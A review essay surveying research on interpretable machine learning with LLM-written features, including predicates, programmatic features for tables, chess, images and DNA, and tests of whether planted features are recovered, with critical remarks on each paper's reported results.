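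Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, address tasks with only a handful of labelled examples. They classify a text by its similarity to each concept, without training a separate predictor. However, high similarity doesn't guarantee that a concept is true of the text. A letter that denies any late payment may still be very similar to the concept "late payment".

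Other methods change how the concepts are chosen or combined. BC-LLM, Feng and colleagues' method, replaces one concept at a time and treats the search as Bayesian inference. The LLM's proposals reflect its prior knowledge, and a partly random acceptance rule lets the search move among sets of concepts that are plausible given the data. The method returns a sample of these sets instead of a single best set, which is appropriate if, as Rudin points out, many different models may fit about equally well. LLM-Symbolic Programs (Wang and colleagues, 2025) arrange natural-language prompts in a tree, so that the answer to one prompt determines which prompt comes next.

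### Predicting brain responses from questions

Models built with a method called QA-Emb sometimes need only a few questions. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) used the method to predict brain activity in three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner. GPT-4 wrote 674 yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?". Two smaller LLMs answered them for the ten words before each moment of the story. A ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) then used the answers to predict activity at about 100,000 points in each brain.

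The predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the measured activity on stories not used to train the regression. That is low in absolute terms, so the comparison with other models matters more. The average correlation was 26 percent higher than that of Eng1000, an established readable model whose 985 features record how often words occur together. It was 5 percent higher than that of BERT, an older language model, and 7 percent lower than that of the best of several Llama models. For one of the three people, a version with 29 questions reached 0.122, compared with 0.118 for Eng1000.

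The weights also show where in the brain each question helps prediction. The question of whether a sentence describes a physical setting had large weights in regions that neuroscientists already associate with places. The question about physical actions had large weights mainly on the right side, a pattern that earlier research does not clearly explain. Benara and colleagues treat this pattern as a possible lead for neuroscience, but it could also reflect an error in the LLM's answers or some other property of sentences about actions.

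QA-Emb needs an LLM call for every question on every text. To avoid making so many calls, Benara and colleagues trained one small network to give all 674 answers at once. It matched the original answers only 88.5 percent of the time, yet the average correlation fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. They explain that each prediction combines many questions and stretches of text, so individual mistakes partly cancel out. Good predictions therefore do not show that the individual answers are correct.

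A later method, CQG-MBQA, clusters similar texts and has an LLM write questions that distinguish the clusters. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) describes CQG-MBQA's embeddings as comparable to opaque ones and builds its own question-generation method on CQG-MBQA. Such embeddings are meant for comparing texts in general, so the questions don't have to be relevant to a particular outcome. A lender would still need questions that separate good loans from bad ones.

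### Sixty-two features against SciBERT

Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, compared readable features with word counts on five data sets. On two of these, CORD-19 and M17+, which contain abstracts of research articles, they also compared the features with SciBERT, a network trained on scientific papers. The task in CORD-19 is to predict whether an article on coronaviruses is cited more than the median, and the task in M17+ is to predict which of five grades a panel of experts gave an article.

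For the articles, the researchers chose seven criteria themselves, including rigour, novelty and grammar. They split the criteria for discipline and type of research into separate yes-or-no features, which gave 62 features in total, compared with the 768 numbers in a SciBERT embedding. Llama 2, an open LLM, assigned the values. For the other three data sets, GPT-4o proposed the features after seeing 40 example rows, and the cheaper GPT-4o mini assigned the values.

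| Data set | What the model predicts | LLM features | Word counts | SciBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORD-19 | high or low citation rate | 59.7% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| M17+ | expert grade from 1 to 5 | 35.5% | 34.3% | 40.8% |
| BANKING77 | which of 77 requests a bank customer makes | 59% | 77% | not tested |
| Hate Speech | whether a forum sentence is hate speech | 65% | 87% | not tested |
| Food Hazard | type of hazard in a product recall | 93% | 91% | not tested |

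Balek and colleagues describe the LLM features as performing similarly to SciBERT. This is fair for citations but generous for expert grades, where SciBERT was 5.3 points ahead. The LLM features' lead over word counts on grades was about five of the 400 test articles. Combining the LLM features with word counts helped more, giving 65.3 percent on citations and 39.3 percent on grades. The LLM features therefore seem to contain some information that word counts miss, even where they don't perform better on their own.

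Accuracy is misleading on the Hate Speech data, because a classifier that never reports hate speech also gets 87 percent. The word-count model found only 14 percent of the hateful sentences. The model with LLM features found 54 percent, but it also raised many more false alarms. In the Food Hazard model, one of the most important features, "hazard_type", is the LLM's own guess at the answer, so the model is partly an LLM classifier. The features for BANKING77 include a similar guess at the customer's intent.

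The predictors in these comparisons were random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees. A reader can understand each feature but can't easily follow how hundreds of trees combine them. Balek and colleagues therefore used SHAP, a tool that estimates, after the model makes a prediction, how much each feature contributed to it. Rudin wanted to make this kind of after-the-fact explanation unnecessary.

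They also derived short rules from the features. According to one, an article in the M17+ data would get a better grade if its rigour rose from medium to high and it became replicable. The rules describe only correlations. All six of the main rules for citations involve changing "replicable" from yes to no, which would make a paper worse without giving its author any reason to expect more citations.

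Cost is no longer much of an obstacle for experiments of this size. Assigning the automatically proposed features for all five data sets cost about nine dollars through OpenAI's batch service, which charges half price and returns results within 24 hours.

### Revising predicates in response to errors

Most of these methods choose their features once, or add new ones without dropping the old. Butler and colleagues tested whether it helps to keep revising the features while holding their number at ten. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes and evaluates the predicates, then revises them based on where the logistic regression made errors and how much each predicate contributed.

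They used 500 examples from each of three data sets. AG News contains news items on four topics, GoEmotions contains online comments that each express one of seven emotions, and HELOC contains the credit reports from the FICO competition that Rudin cites, which Butler and colleagues converted to text. They trained on 80 percent of the examples, allowed 15 rounds of revision, and averaged the test accuracy over three ways of dividing the data.

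| Method | AG News | GoEmotions | HELOC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 80.0% | 31.3% | 62.3% | 57.9% |
| Ten predicates, written once | 82.7% | 34.7% | 65.3% | 60.9% |
| Ten predicates, revised | 81.3% | 41.0% | 69.0% | 63.8% |
| Haiku classifies directly | 89.7% | 38.7% | 50.7% | 59.7% |

The revised predicates have the best average only because of the credit data. On the two sets of ordinary text, direct classification averages 64.2 percent and the revised predicates 61.2 percent. Direct classification did best on AG News, where the category names already give an LLM most of the information it needs. Ten yes-or-no answers can also omit details that help classify an unusual article.

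Revision helped most on GoEmotions. The first set included "Presence of exclamation marks", which was true of comments across several emotions. The writer replaced it with a predicate about concrete threats or aggression, aimed at anger. The first accepted revision raised the cross-validation score by 10 to 12 points, after which the score levelled off. The gain on the test data was smaller, at 6.3 points. Such a gap is normal when the same score is used both to select a set and to judge it.

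On HELOC, Haiku's direct answers were barely better than chance. It called about four in five applicants risky, although only half of all applicants were. It recognised at least 80 percent of the risky applicants but no more than 26 percent of the safe ones. The regression on revised predicates had much closer accuracy rates for the two groups. Its largest weight, 0.652, is for a predicate about using more than 40 percent of the available revolving credit, and changes the odds by a factor of about 1.9. The smallest, 0.050, changes them by only about 5 percent.

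This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of readable features, because the regression learned from 400 labelled applicants while Haiku had no labelled examples. A few might have been enough to correct Haiku's tendency to classify nearly everyone as risky. Butler and colleagues also don't compare their predicates with a logistic regression on the original columns of the credit data, which would be readable too because those columns already have clear meanings.

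The samples are also small. With 100 test examples, an accuracy of 69 percent has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and averaging over three splits reduces this only somewhat. Haiku's failure on HELOC and its lead on AG News are too large to plausibly be due to chance. Chance could much more easily explain the average gain of 2.9 points from revision and the 2.3-point lead over direct classification on GoEmotions.

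The paper is also inconsistent about how much the revision changed. According to the text, two of the original HELOC predicates survived, but a chart shows seven. For AG News, nine of the ten predicates were replaced according to the text, but no revision improved on the first set according to a table caption. These discrepancies don't directly affect the accuracy figures, but they make it hard to tell what the extra rounds contributed.

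Haiku both writes the predicates and answers them, so it may write predicates that it answers consistently but that a person or a different LLM would interpret differently. Butler and colleagues leave tests with other models to future work and recommend checking the feature values separately from the final accuracy. Their accuracy figures don't measure whether a predicate is true of the texts for which Haiku answers "yes".

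Revising predicates for ten rounds on 500 examples takes 5,010 LLM calls during training, compared with 501 for predicates written once. After training, both versions need one call for each new text. Butler and colleagues found little benefit beyond ten rounds.

Of the concurrent methods Butler and colleagues name, the closest is AutoQual, which predicts review quality with a linear model. It chooses predicates by mutual information, a measure of how much a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the answer, and keeps several promising sets of them as it searches. Butler and colleagues did not run AutoQual on their data. A direct comparison would need the same labelled texts, the same evaluator and far more than 100 test examples. It could show whether sending errors back to the writer works better than generating many predicates and selecting the most informative ones.

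## Prediction experiments with features written as code

Researchers first asked LLMs to write features as code for tabular data, where a useful new feature may be a simple combination of two existing columns. Later experiments used chess positions, images, essays and DNA, which require the writer model to produce longer programs.

### Adding columns to a table

Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023) introduced a method called CAAFE in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science*. It gives the writer model a description of the data, the name and type of each column, the share of missing values and ten sample rows. The writer adds a column in Python, with a comment on why it should be useful. On medical data, for instance, it wrote a feature that is 1 for patients with a runny nose and a temperature of at least 38 degrees. CAAFE then refits the predictor and keeps the column if the scores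 improve on average over ten random splits of the data. The writer receives the scores and any error messages before its next attempt.

When GPT-4 wrote the features and TabPFN, a neural network for small tables, made the predictions, the mean AUROC on 14 data sets rose from 0.798 to 0.822. About three quarters of this gain comes from a single data set, where the task is to predict from the final board of a tic-tac-toe game whether x has won. GPT-4 wrote functions that count completed lines, and the AUROC rose from 0.699 to 0.954. TabPFN could already solve this task perfectly with the full training data, so Hollmann and colleagues had given it fewer examples. The second-largest gain was on another data set whose description explains how its creators constructed it. On the remaining twelve, the average gain was only 0.003. GPT-4 therefore helped most when an exact rule existed and the data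 set's description largely revealed it.

In *Large Language Models Can Automatically Engineer Features for Few-Shot Tabular Learning*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2024) give the language model labelled examples but no scores. Their method, FeatLLM, is meant for tasks with only a handful of examples. In the first prompt, they ask GPT-3.5 to use general knowledge to describe how each column should relate to the outcome, and then to write ten conditions per class that also fit the examples. They use a second prompt to turn the conditions into Python, and a linear model learns a weight of zero or more for each. They repeat the whole process 20 times and average the predictions. With four labelled examples, FeatLLM's mean AUROC on 11 data sets was 77.9 percent, compared with 70.3 percent for the best alternative and 65.5 percent for logistic regression on the original columns. On a credit-risk table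 with 16 examples, however, FeatLLM reached 56.6 percent and logistic regression 58.3 percent.

Asking the language model for general knowledge first works a little like the prior in imitative generalisation. When Han and colleagues added irrelevant columns from a table about income to data on heart disease, only 1 to 2 percent of the rules used them. But when the extra columns came from closely related data, the model could still write rules about false relationships.

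*Optimized Feature Generation for Tabular Data via LLMs with Decision Tree Reasoning* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents OCTree, a method that gives the language model more feedback. The model first proposes a name for a new column and then a rule for computing it. After each attempt, it receives all the earlier rules with their scores and a small decision tree for each rule. Each tree is fitted to the table with the new column, written as if-else statements, and shows which columns and thresholds help to predict the outcome. With GPT-4o as the language model, OCTree reduced the error of XGBoost, a widely used predictor that combines many trees, by between 2.3 and 17.1 percent in relative terms on five data sets. On a disease data set, for example, the error rate fell from 28.1 to 25.7 percent, while the results varied by about seven points between random splits.

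*From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fourth method, LLM-FE (2025), as a search over programs that combines an LLM's proposals with evolutionary optimisation, which uses the better candidates as starting points for new ones. It isn't clear that the type of feedback makes much difference. In a comparison in *SymboLLM-FE* (2026), OCTree and LLM-FE differ by less than one point on five of six results with TabPFN as the predictor. The same is true of CAAFE and OCTree with a small neural network.

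### Why the new columns can be hard to read

Mahesh and colleagues argue that experts often struggle to interpret or validate such features because the methods optimise them for prediction. They don't test this on experts, and some of the features are easy to understand, such as a column for fever with a runny nose. However, OCTree can build new columns from ones it generated earlier, so a reader may have to trace a definition back through several steps. It also generates a column's name before the rule that defines it, so the name may not match the rule. In an illustration by Nam and colleagues, the column "Is a Smoker" is true for anyone with a fever and difficulty breathing.

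OCTree also works on tables with anonymised column names and values, where it reduced XGBoost's error by an average of 5 percent. A doctor or a loan officer could not interpret a formula made of these columns, even if it predicted well.

The number of features also affects readability. For a task with two classes, FeatLLM's 20 runs produce 400 conditions. A single run produces only 20, but using just one lowered the AUROC by an average of 6.5 points. Han and colleagues list interpretability as a goal for future work. Each column that CAAFE adds is a few lines of code, but CAAFE gets its best scores by feeding those columns to TabPFN, an opaque neural network.

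The comments that accompany CAAFE's features can at least expose a bad one. Hollmann and colleagues invented a data set in which the task is to tell doctors from nurses by their first names, and gave GPT-4 a sample in which all the doctors had typically male names. GPT-4 proposed a feature for names ending in "a" and explained in its comment that the two professions might have a gender bias. A person who reads the comment can reject the feature, whereas the feature would improve the validation scores if the full data had the same bias. Hollmann and colleagues also warn that a comment can sound logical but have no basis in reality.

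### F2: scoring all features together

Poesia and Sampaio work with inputs that have no meaningful columns. Their LeaPR (Learned Programmatic Representations) models use up to 1,000 Python functions as features for a random forest. They developed two methods, F2 and D-ID3, for obtaining the functions.

F2 adapts FunSearch, a 2024 method in which an LLM writes programs, receives their scores and tries to improve on them. FunSearch can score each program on its own because each one is a complete solution. A feature is only one input to a predictor, so its usefulness depends on which features the predictor already has.

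Scoring a new feature by how much it lowers the error when added to the existing ones favours features that are added early. Suppose a chess model has an error of 0.25 without any features, 0.18 with only the material difference, 0.19 with only a count of attacked squares, and 0.16 with both (the numbers are invented). The material difference scores 0.07 if it is added first and 0.03 if it is added second, while the count of attacked squares scores 0.06 if added first and 0.02 if added second. The hundredth feature can remove only the error that the first 99 left. Poesia and Sampaio report that, with this kind of scoring, the list of top features hardly changes after the first few rounds.

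F2 therefore scores all the features again in every round:

1. It trains a random forest on all the features found so far.
2. It calculates the importance of each feature, based on how much the tests that use it help the trees to separate examples with different outcomes.
3. The writer model receives the code and importance of the top features and of some randomly chosen others, and proposes ten new functions.
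4. F2 discards functions that crash, take too long or return an invalid number on a sample of training examples, and adds the rest.

The importance of a feature doesn't depend on when the writer proposed it. In one of the chess prompts, a feature that compares how many squares each side's pieces attack has an importance of 0.329, while the material difference has 0.199. But similar features share their importance, so a low score may mean that a feature is redundant rather than uninformative.

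### D-ID3: a new feature for the worst leaf

D-ID3 is a variant of ID3, a classic algorithm for growing decision trees. ID3 starts with a single group of all the training examples. It then repeatedly picks a group, called a leaf, and splits it in two by comparing one feature with a threshold. ID3 chooses from a fixed list of features, but D-ID3 prompts an LLM for new ones for each split.

In each round, D-ID3 finds the leaf that accounts for the most training error. The writer model receives the tests that lead to this leaf. If the inputs can be shown as text, it also receives some of the leaf's examples with their correct values. One chess prompt, for instance, concerns positions in which White is less than three points ahead in material and which meet two other conditions on the number of pieces and the squares they attack. The writer model then proposes features to separate the strong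 positions in this group from the weak ones.

D-ID3 tries these features, along with all the candidates from earlier splits on the same path, and picks the best combination of feature and threshold. For chess, the best split leaves the least variance within the two new groups. Suppose a leaf contains four positions in which White's chances of winning are 10, 20, 70 and 80 percent, which gives a variance of 925. A feature that separates the first two from the last two leaves a variance of 25 in each group. A feature that groups 10 with 70 and 20 with 80 leaves 900 in each, so it is almost useless.

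Since each leaf contains similar positions, the features tend to become more specific as the tree grows. Early in one run, GPT-4o-mini wrote six lines of code that add up the value of the pieces. Late in another, GPT-5-mini wrote 51 lines that measure how close each side's pawns are to promotion and give extra weight to those that no enemy pawn can stop.

After 1,000 rounds, D-ID3 discards the tree but keeps its features. For both methods, Poesia and Sampaio then train a new random forest with 500 trees, each up to 50 levels deep. A D-ID3 run with GPT-5-mini cost between 50 cents and five dollars, and F2 runs cost about a tenth as much because they need only 100 LLM calls. The runs took 5 to 24 hours on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

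### Chess positions

The chess models estimate White's probability of winning. Poesia and Sampaio compare these estimates with those of the engine Stockfish on 1,000 held-out positions. They also use each model to select a move by estimating the value of the position after each legal move, and count how often the selected move is Stockfish's top choice. As a baseline, they trained a 270-million-parameter Transformer, the type of neural network behind most LLMs.

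| Model | Training positions | Error (RMSE) | Correlation with Stockfish | Picks Stockfish's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | none | – | – | 11.4% |
| Random forest on raw squares | 200,000 | .248 | .306 | 14.5% |
| F2 with GPT-5-mini | 200,000 | .169 | .762 | 31.4% |
| F2 with GPT-4o-mini | 200,000 | .163 | .783 | 16.7% |
| D-ID3 with GPT-5-mini | 200,000 | .160 | .789 | 33.5% |
| D-ID3 with GPT-4o-mini | 200,000 | .156 | .806 | 17.2% |
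| Transformer | 50 million | .161 | .795 | 30.3% |
| Transformer, as trained by its designers | 500 million | – | – | 58.5% |

The difference between the first random forest and the others clearly comes from the features, since all of them were trained on the same number of positions. The comparison with the smaller Transformer run is harder to interpret. The LeaPR models matched its error with 250 times fewer positions, but the writer models already knew a lot about chess from their own training, while the Transformer had to learn the game from the positions alone. The Transformer also improved much more with additional positions, as the run with 500 million shows, whereas Poesia and Sampaio found almost no benefit from training their random forests on more than 200,000.

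The model with the lowest error in estimating who is winning is poor at choosing moves. This may be because the error is an average over very different positions, and a feature such as the material difference is enough to distinguish most of them. To choose a move, a model has to compare positions that differ by only one move, and most of those have the same material. GPT-5-mini may have written more features that pick up such small differences, although Poesia and Sampaio don't test this explanation.

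D-ID3 with GPT-5-mini chose Stockfish's move 3.2 percentage points more often than the smaller Transformer did. If both percentages come from the 1,000 held-out positions, each has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could explain the difference. The Transformer's designers also trained a version that scored moves directly, using 15 billion examples. It picked the best move 63.5 percent of the time and played at grandmaster level.

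### Images and text

For images, D-ID3 gave the writer only the names of the classes in each leaf, such as "digit 5" and "digit 8", and not the pictures, so the writer had to guess how the classes would differ in a small grey picture. To tell a 5 from an 8, GPT-5-mini wrote 30 lines that count the ends of the pen strokes, since an 8 is made of closed loops and has no ends. The second image set, Fashion-MNIST, contains small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags.

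| Model | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (image network) | 98.71% | 89.54% |
| EfficientNetV2 (image network) | 98.8% | 90.94% |
| Random forest on raw pixels | 95.6% | 88.29% |
| D-ID3 with GPT-5-mini | 96.91% | 88.51% |
| D-ID3 with GPT-4o-mini | 93.71% | 83.80% |
| F2 with GPT-5-mini | 92.54% | 85.77% |
| F2 with GPT-4o-mini | 89.26% | 80.26% |

Three of the four LeaPR models are less accurate than a random forest that receives only pixels. The fourth is better than that forest by 1.3 points on digits and 0.2 points on clothes. On digits it makes more than twice as many errors as either neural network, although Poesia and Sampaio call the best LeaPR models comparable to the networks. The results on these images therefore don't show much benefit from programmatic features, at least when the language model writing them can't look at the images.

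The text data come from Ghostbuster, a detector of AI-generated writing, and consist of essays, stories and news articles written by people, ChatGPT and Claude. Detectors are scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are AI-generated with the share of AI-generated texts that the detector flags. The LeaPR models scored between 97.7 and 98.8, compared with 99.0 for Ghostbuster and 98.1 for RoBERTa, a neural network fine-tuned for the task. According to the paper, all the LeaPR models beat every baseline except Ghostbuster, but in its table F2 with GPT-5-mini scored slightly lower than RoBERTa.

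### Using SHAP to inspect the forest

To find out which features the random forests rely on, Poesia and Sampaio use SHAP, as Balek and colleagues did. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and measures how the prediction changes as the feature values become known one by one. The change from each feature depends on the order, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

Suppose the bank's model predicts a 30 percent risk of default for the average applicant. Given only that an applicant has paid late, it predicts 50 percent. Given only that her account is old, it predicts 25 percent, and given both, 40 percent. The late payment adds 20 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 17.5 points. The old account subtracts 5 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is −7.5. The two values add up to the 10 points by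 which her prediction exceeds the average. With hundreds of features there are too many orders to try, so SHAP software uses mathematical shortcuts or estimates.

On the Ghostbuster data, two of the three most important features concerned types of quotation marks, including the share that are curly instead of straight. The other was the share of characters inside brackets. People mostly used one kind of quotation mark throughout a text, perhaps because of their device settings, while AI-generated texts often mixed the two. Texts with more than a tenth of their characters in brackets were almost all by people.

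Readable features were useful here because they showed what the detector relies on without anyone having to suspect quotation marks beforehand. They also cast doubt on its F1 score of 98.8, which was measured on texts of the same kind as the training texts. A detector that depends on quotation marks could easily fail if a word processor converted them all to one type.

### Land birds on water

The Waterbird data set, which contains pictures of land birds and water birds, closely resembles Barnes's example of huskies on snow. Most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water, but some appear in front of the wrong background. A classifier can therefore classify most of the pictures correctly by using the background.

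Poesia and Sampaio trained a LeaPR model on these pictures using F2 and GPT-5-mini. It recognised 100 percent of the land birds on land but only 84 percent of those on water. They applied SHAP to the first land bird on water that the model misclassified. The top feature measures how colourful the centre of the picture is. The next two compare blue with green in the centre and count green pixels there, and their descriptions mention vegetation. GPT-5-mini had also written features for the bird itself, such as the share of reddish pixels in the centre, but the random forest did not use them.

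This is convincing evidence that the model used the background, because the drop in accuracy and the descriptions both indicate this. But the SHAP values are for only one picture. Poesia and Sampaio suggest using such findings to debug models and data sets. The next step would be to delete the vegetation features, retrain the forest and check whether it recognises more land birds on water, but they don't report doing this.

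As in the husky example, the training did not favour the more plausible features, because F2 rewards features only for their importance to the forest.

### Readable functions in an unreadable forest

Poesia and Sampaio describe LeaPR models as interpretable, which is largely true of the individual functions. A chess player who can program could read the function that computes the material difference in less than a minute. But a chess model with 1,000 features and 50,000 lines of code would average 50 lines per feature.

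The forest is a bigger obstacle. One prediction can require up to 25,000 comparisons, with up to 50 in each of the 500 trees. A SHAP value measures how much a feature contributed to the result, but doesn't show which comparisons led to it or how the features interacted. So although a reader can easily check what each feature in a LeaPR model computes, the model's simulatability is very low.

Poesia and Sampaio name two main limits of their work. Each function works directly on the input and can't use the results of other functions, whereas deep neural networks build complex features out of simpler ones. The experiments were also small, and both finding the features and training the forests would have to scale better to compete with neural networks on large datasets.

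### One shallow tree for DNA

Later work has applied similar methods to other inputs. *Long Text to Predictive Features* (2026), for instance, searches over executable programs to obtain features from long texts. The method most similar to D-ID3 is DEFT, by Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees*. Like D-ID3, DEFT uses an LLM to generate new features at each split, but it keeps the tree as the predictor.

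DNA poses the same problem as the chessboard, because a single letter at a single position rarely means much. An ordinary decision tree can't reliably learn to detect the sequence "TATA" if it has to test one position at a time. For each split, GPT-4o therefore proposes candidate features, writing a reason, a name, a description and a Python function for each. It then receives the candidates' scores and revises the features over 20 rounds. One of the resulting features is the share of the letter G in a certain stretch of the sequence.

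The trees have at most six levels, so a prediction takes no more than six comparisons. DEFT predicted where the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA will pause with 86.9 percent accuracy, compared with 75.0 percent for an ordinary decision tree and 86.8 and 87.6 percent for two neural networks. Its accuracy was also close to that of the networks on a second task and fell between them on a third. However, the better network ranked the sequences from most to least likely more accurately than DEFT did on all three tasks.

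Huynh and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost by keeping the features simple. Their prompts normally require features that a biologist can understand immediately and that don't combine several complex phenomena. Without these requirements, the accuracy of a tree with a single split rose from 76.2 to 81.0 percent, and the code became more complex. With three levels, the gain was only 1.1 points, from 85.6 to 86.7 percent, so a slightly deeper tree can make up for much of the accuracy lost with simple features.

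A version whose prompts didn't mention biology remained competitive, so specialist knowledge seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Huynh and colleagues attribute this version's performance to the repeated revision. They also argue that a biologist could carry out the tree's computations by hand. This is plausible given the tree's size, but they base the claim on the model's structure and the complexity of its code, not on a test with biologists.

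### Screening startup founders

Mahesh and colleagues use short programs to predict which startup founders will succeed. Their data set, VCBench, contains anonymised profiles of 4,500 founders, 9 percent of whom later took their company public, sold it or raised more than 500 million dollars. GPT-5.2 receives the profiles of 60 successful and 60 unsuccessful founders and writes 30 yes-or-no rules in Python. One rule checks whether a founder attended a top-50 university and has previously sold a company or taken one public.

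The rules then run on all the profiles without the LLM. An evaluator model that judged each of the 30 rules separately for each founder would have to give 135,000 answers. Mahesh and colleagues wrongly claim that FeatLLM also needs the LLM for every case. FeatLLM turns its conditions into code too. The paper they cite for it is by Balek and colleagues, whose method does need an LLM to assign the values.

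A rule passes if the founders it covers succeed more often than average, the difference is statistically significant, and the rule covers between 1 and 50 percent of all founders. A logistic regression combines the rules that pass. The program then groups founders who satisfy similar rules and looks for groups in which the rules fail to distinguish successful founders from unsuccessful ones. GPT-5.2 receives examples from these groups and writes another 30 rules.

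The results depend on the measure used. Precision is the share of selected founders who succeed, and recall is the share of successful founders whom the model selects. F0.5 combines the two and gives more weight to precision.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading venture capital firms | 23.0% | 5.2% | 10.7% |
| GPT-4o judges each founder | 30.0% | 16.3% | 25.7% |
| Rules, first round | 30.6% | 21.0% | 27.7% |
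| Rules, second round | 37.5% | 16.3% | 25.0% |

Mahesh and colleagues present the second round as their main result and claim that it outperforms GPT-4o. Its precision is higher than GPT-4o's, but its F0.5 is slightly lower. The first round has a better F0.5 than the second, and F0.5 is the measure they tuned the model for. The second round's reported F0.5 also doesn't fit well with its precision and recall. A precision of 37.5 percent and a recall of 16.3 percent would give an F0.5 of about 29.8 percent, although averaging over different parts of the data could explain some of the discrepancy.

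Their rule selection may also inflate the scores. As they describe the procedure, they test each rule on all 4,500 founders before using cross-validation to measure the regression's accuracy. The outcomes of the held-out founders have therefore already influenced which rules the regression can use. The most impressive rule, for founders with experience in cybersecurity, has a success rate 6.5 times the average, but it covers only 0.38 percent of the founders (about 17 people, ten of whom succeeded), which is below the paper's own minimum of 1 percent.

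An investor could still read this model much more easily than a LeaPR forest. It has a few dozen rules, each with a name, a description, a short line of code and a single weight. The rules can use only structured fields such as job titles, company sizes and university rankings. Mahesh and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a pattern in the wording of a job description may require combining code with an LLM.

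## Experiments in which the true features are known in advance

Mahesh and colleagues could check whether their rules predict which startup founders succeed, but not whether they had found the real reasons, because nobody knows those for certain. Other researchers avoid this problem by building a data set from a rule of their own, hiding the rule from the method, and measuring how much of it the method recovers.

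Suppose a researcher invents 1,000 loan files and labels an applicant as a defaulter whenever the file mentions a late payment. The imaginary bank sends a reminder letter after every late payment and at no other time, so "mentions a late payment" and "mentions a reminder letter" are true of the same files. Either one predicts every label correctly, even in files held back from training. Held-out accuracy therefore can't show which one the researcher used to make the labels, but the researcher knows and can mark "mentions a reminder letter" as wrong. Predictions based on reminder letters would fail if the bank stopped sending them.

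In such an extreme case the right predicate fits the data no better than the wrong one, so researchers usually plant features that they can distinguish using the data. They also have to decide whether to judge recovery by feature values, which would give the reminder letter a perfect score, or by meanings, which would not.

### Recovering topics

Zhong and colleagues tested their method, which turns directions in an embedding space into sentences, on five collections of texts, each with between 4 and 21 existing topic labels. They hid the topics, ran their clustering model on 2,048 texts from each collection, and paired each learned predicate with the topic it overlapped most. They scored each pair by F1, which measures how well the predicate detects texts on that topic, and by similarity of meaning, which GPT-4 rated 1 if the two descriptions meant the same, 0.5 if they were related and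 0 if they weren't.

These are some of the pairs from DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries:

| Hidden topic | Learned predicate | Meaning | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| school | schools | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| athlete | sports | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| company | business and industry | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| book | literary works | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| artist | music | 0.5 | 0.37 |

"Sports" is a milder version of the reminder letter example. It picks out almost the same entries as "athlete" despite having a different meaning, presumably because most sports entries in this collection are about athletes.

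Over the five collections, the average F1 was 0.64, compared with 0.27 when an LLM only read samples and proposed topics. The average score for meaning rose less, from 0.45 to 0.57. The fitting therefore helped more with finding the right group of texts than with naming it. In a classification test with 20 classes, each a combination of a topic, a place and a language, the F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.51 for plain prompting. In a test with topics that changed over time, shuffling the texts lowered the F1 from 0.64 to 0.47, so the method used their order.

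### HypotheSAEs

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduce a method called HypotheSAEs, which uses an LLM only at the end. It trains a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of the texts from an OpenAI model, each 1,536 numbers long. For an embedding e, the SAE computes

z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(e − b₁) + b₂))

ê = W₂z + b₃

The SAE learns the matrices W and the vectors b. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any negative entries to zero. The result, z, has one entry for each of the SAE's features. There are about a thousand features, but at most k are active for any one text. The second line computes ê, which approximates the embedding e, from z, and training minimises the squared distance between e and ê. Because the SAE can use only a few features per text, each feature tends to stand for one recognisable concept.

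The second step selects the features that predict the outcome. A linear regression minimises

average squared error + λ × the sum of the absolute values of the weights

The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and more of them as λ grows. The program adjusts λ until the number of features with nonzero weights equals the number of hypotheses the researcher wants, such as 20. For yes-or-no outcomes, it does the same with logistic regression.

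In the third step, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate a selected feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and writes a concept that distinguishes the two groups. It does this three times. A cheaper model then checks each concept on 200 further texts, and the program keeps the one that best matches the feature.

Movva and colleagues prove a bound on how much predictive power this last step can lose. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a feature, where the outcome lies between 0 and 1. Then

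S(label) ≥ S(SAE feature) − δ

Here δ is a fraction whose numerator is one minus the lower of the label's precision and recall, and whose denominator is the smaller of two shares, that of texts without the feature and that of texts without the label. Suppose an SAE feature is active in a tenth of all headlines, and these get more clicks than their rivals 60 percent of the time, while other headlines do so 45 percent of the time. S is 0.15. If the label has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.97, δ is about 0.056, so the label must separate the headlines by at least 0.094. If precision and recall are both 0.8, δ is 0.22, which is larger than S, so the bound doesn't guarantee any separation. The bound also concerns only prediction, so it can't rule out a label like "mentions a reminder letter".

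For the recovery test, Movva and colleagues took Wikipedia articles and congressional bills that people had sorted into narrow topics. They labelled a text 1 if it belonged to any of the 5 most common topics, or the 15 most common in a harder version, and 0 otherwise. The methods had to recover the separate topics from this label alone. They included BERTopic, which clusters embeddings, and HypoGeniC, which prompts an LLM for hypotheses and revises them in response to errors.

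| Method | Wikipedia, 5 topics: F1 / AUROC | Wikipedia, 15 topics: F1 / AUROC | Bills, 5 topics: F1 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 / 0.84 | 0.47 / 0.84 | 0.67 / 0.89 |
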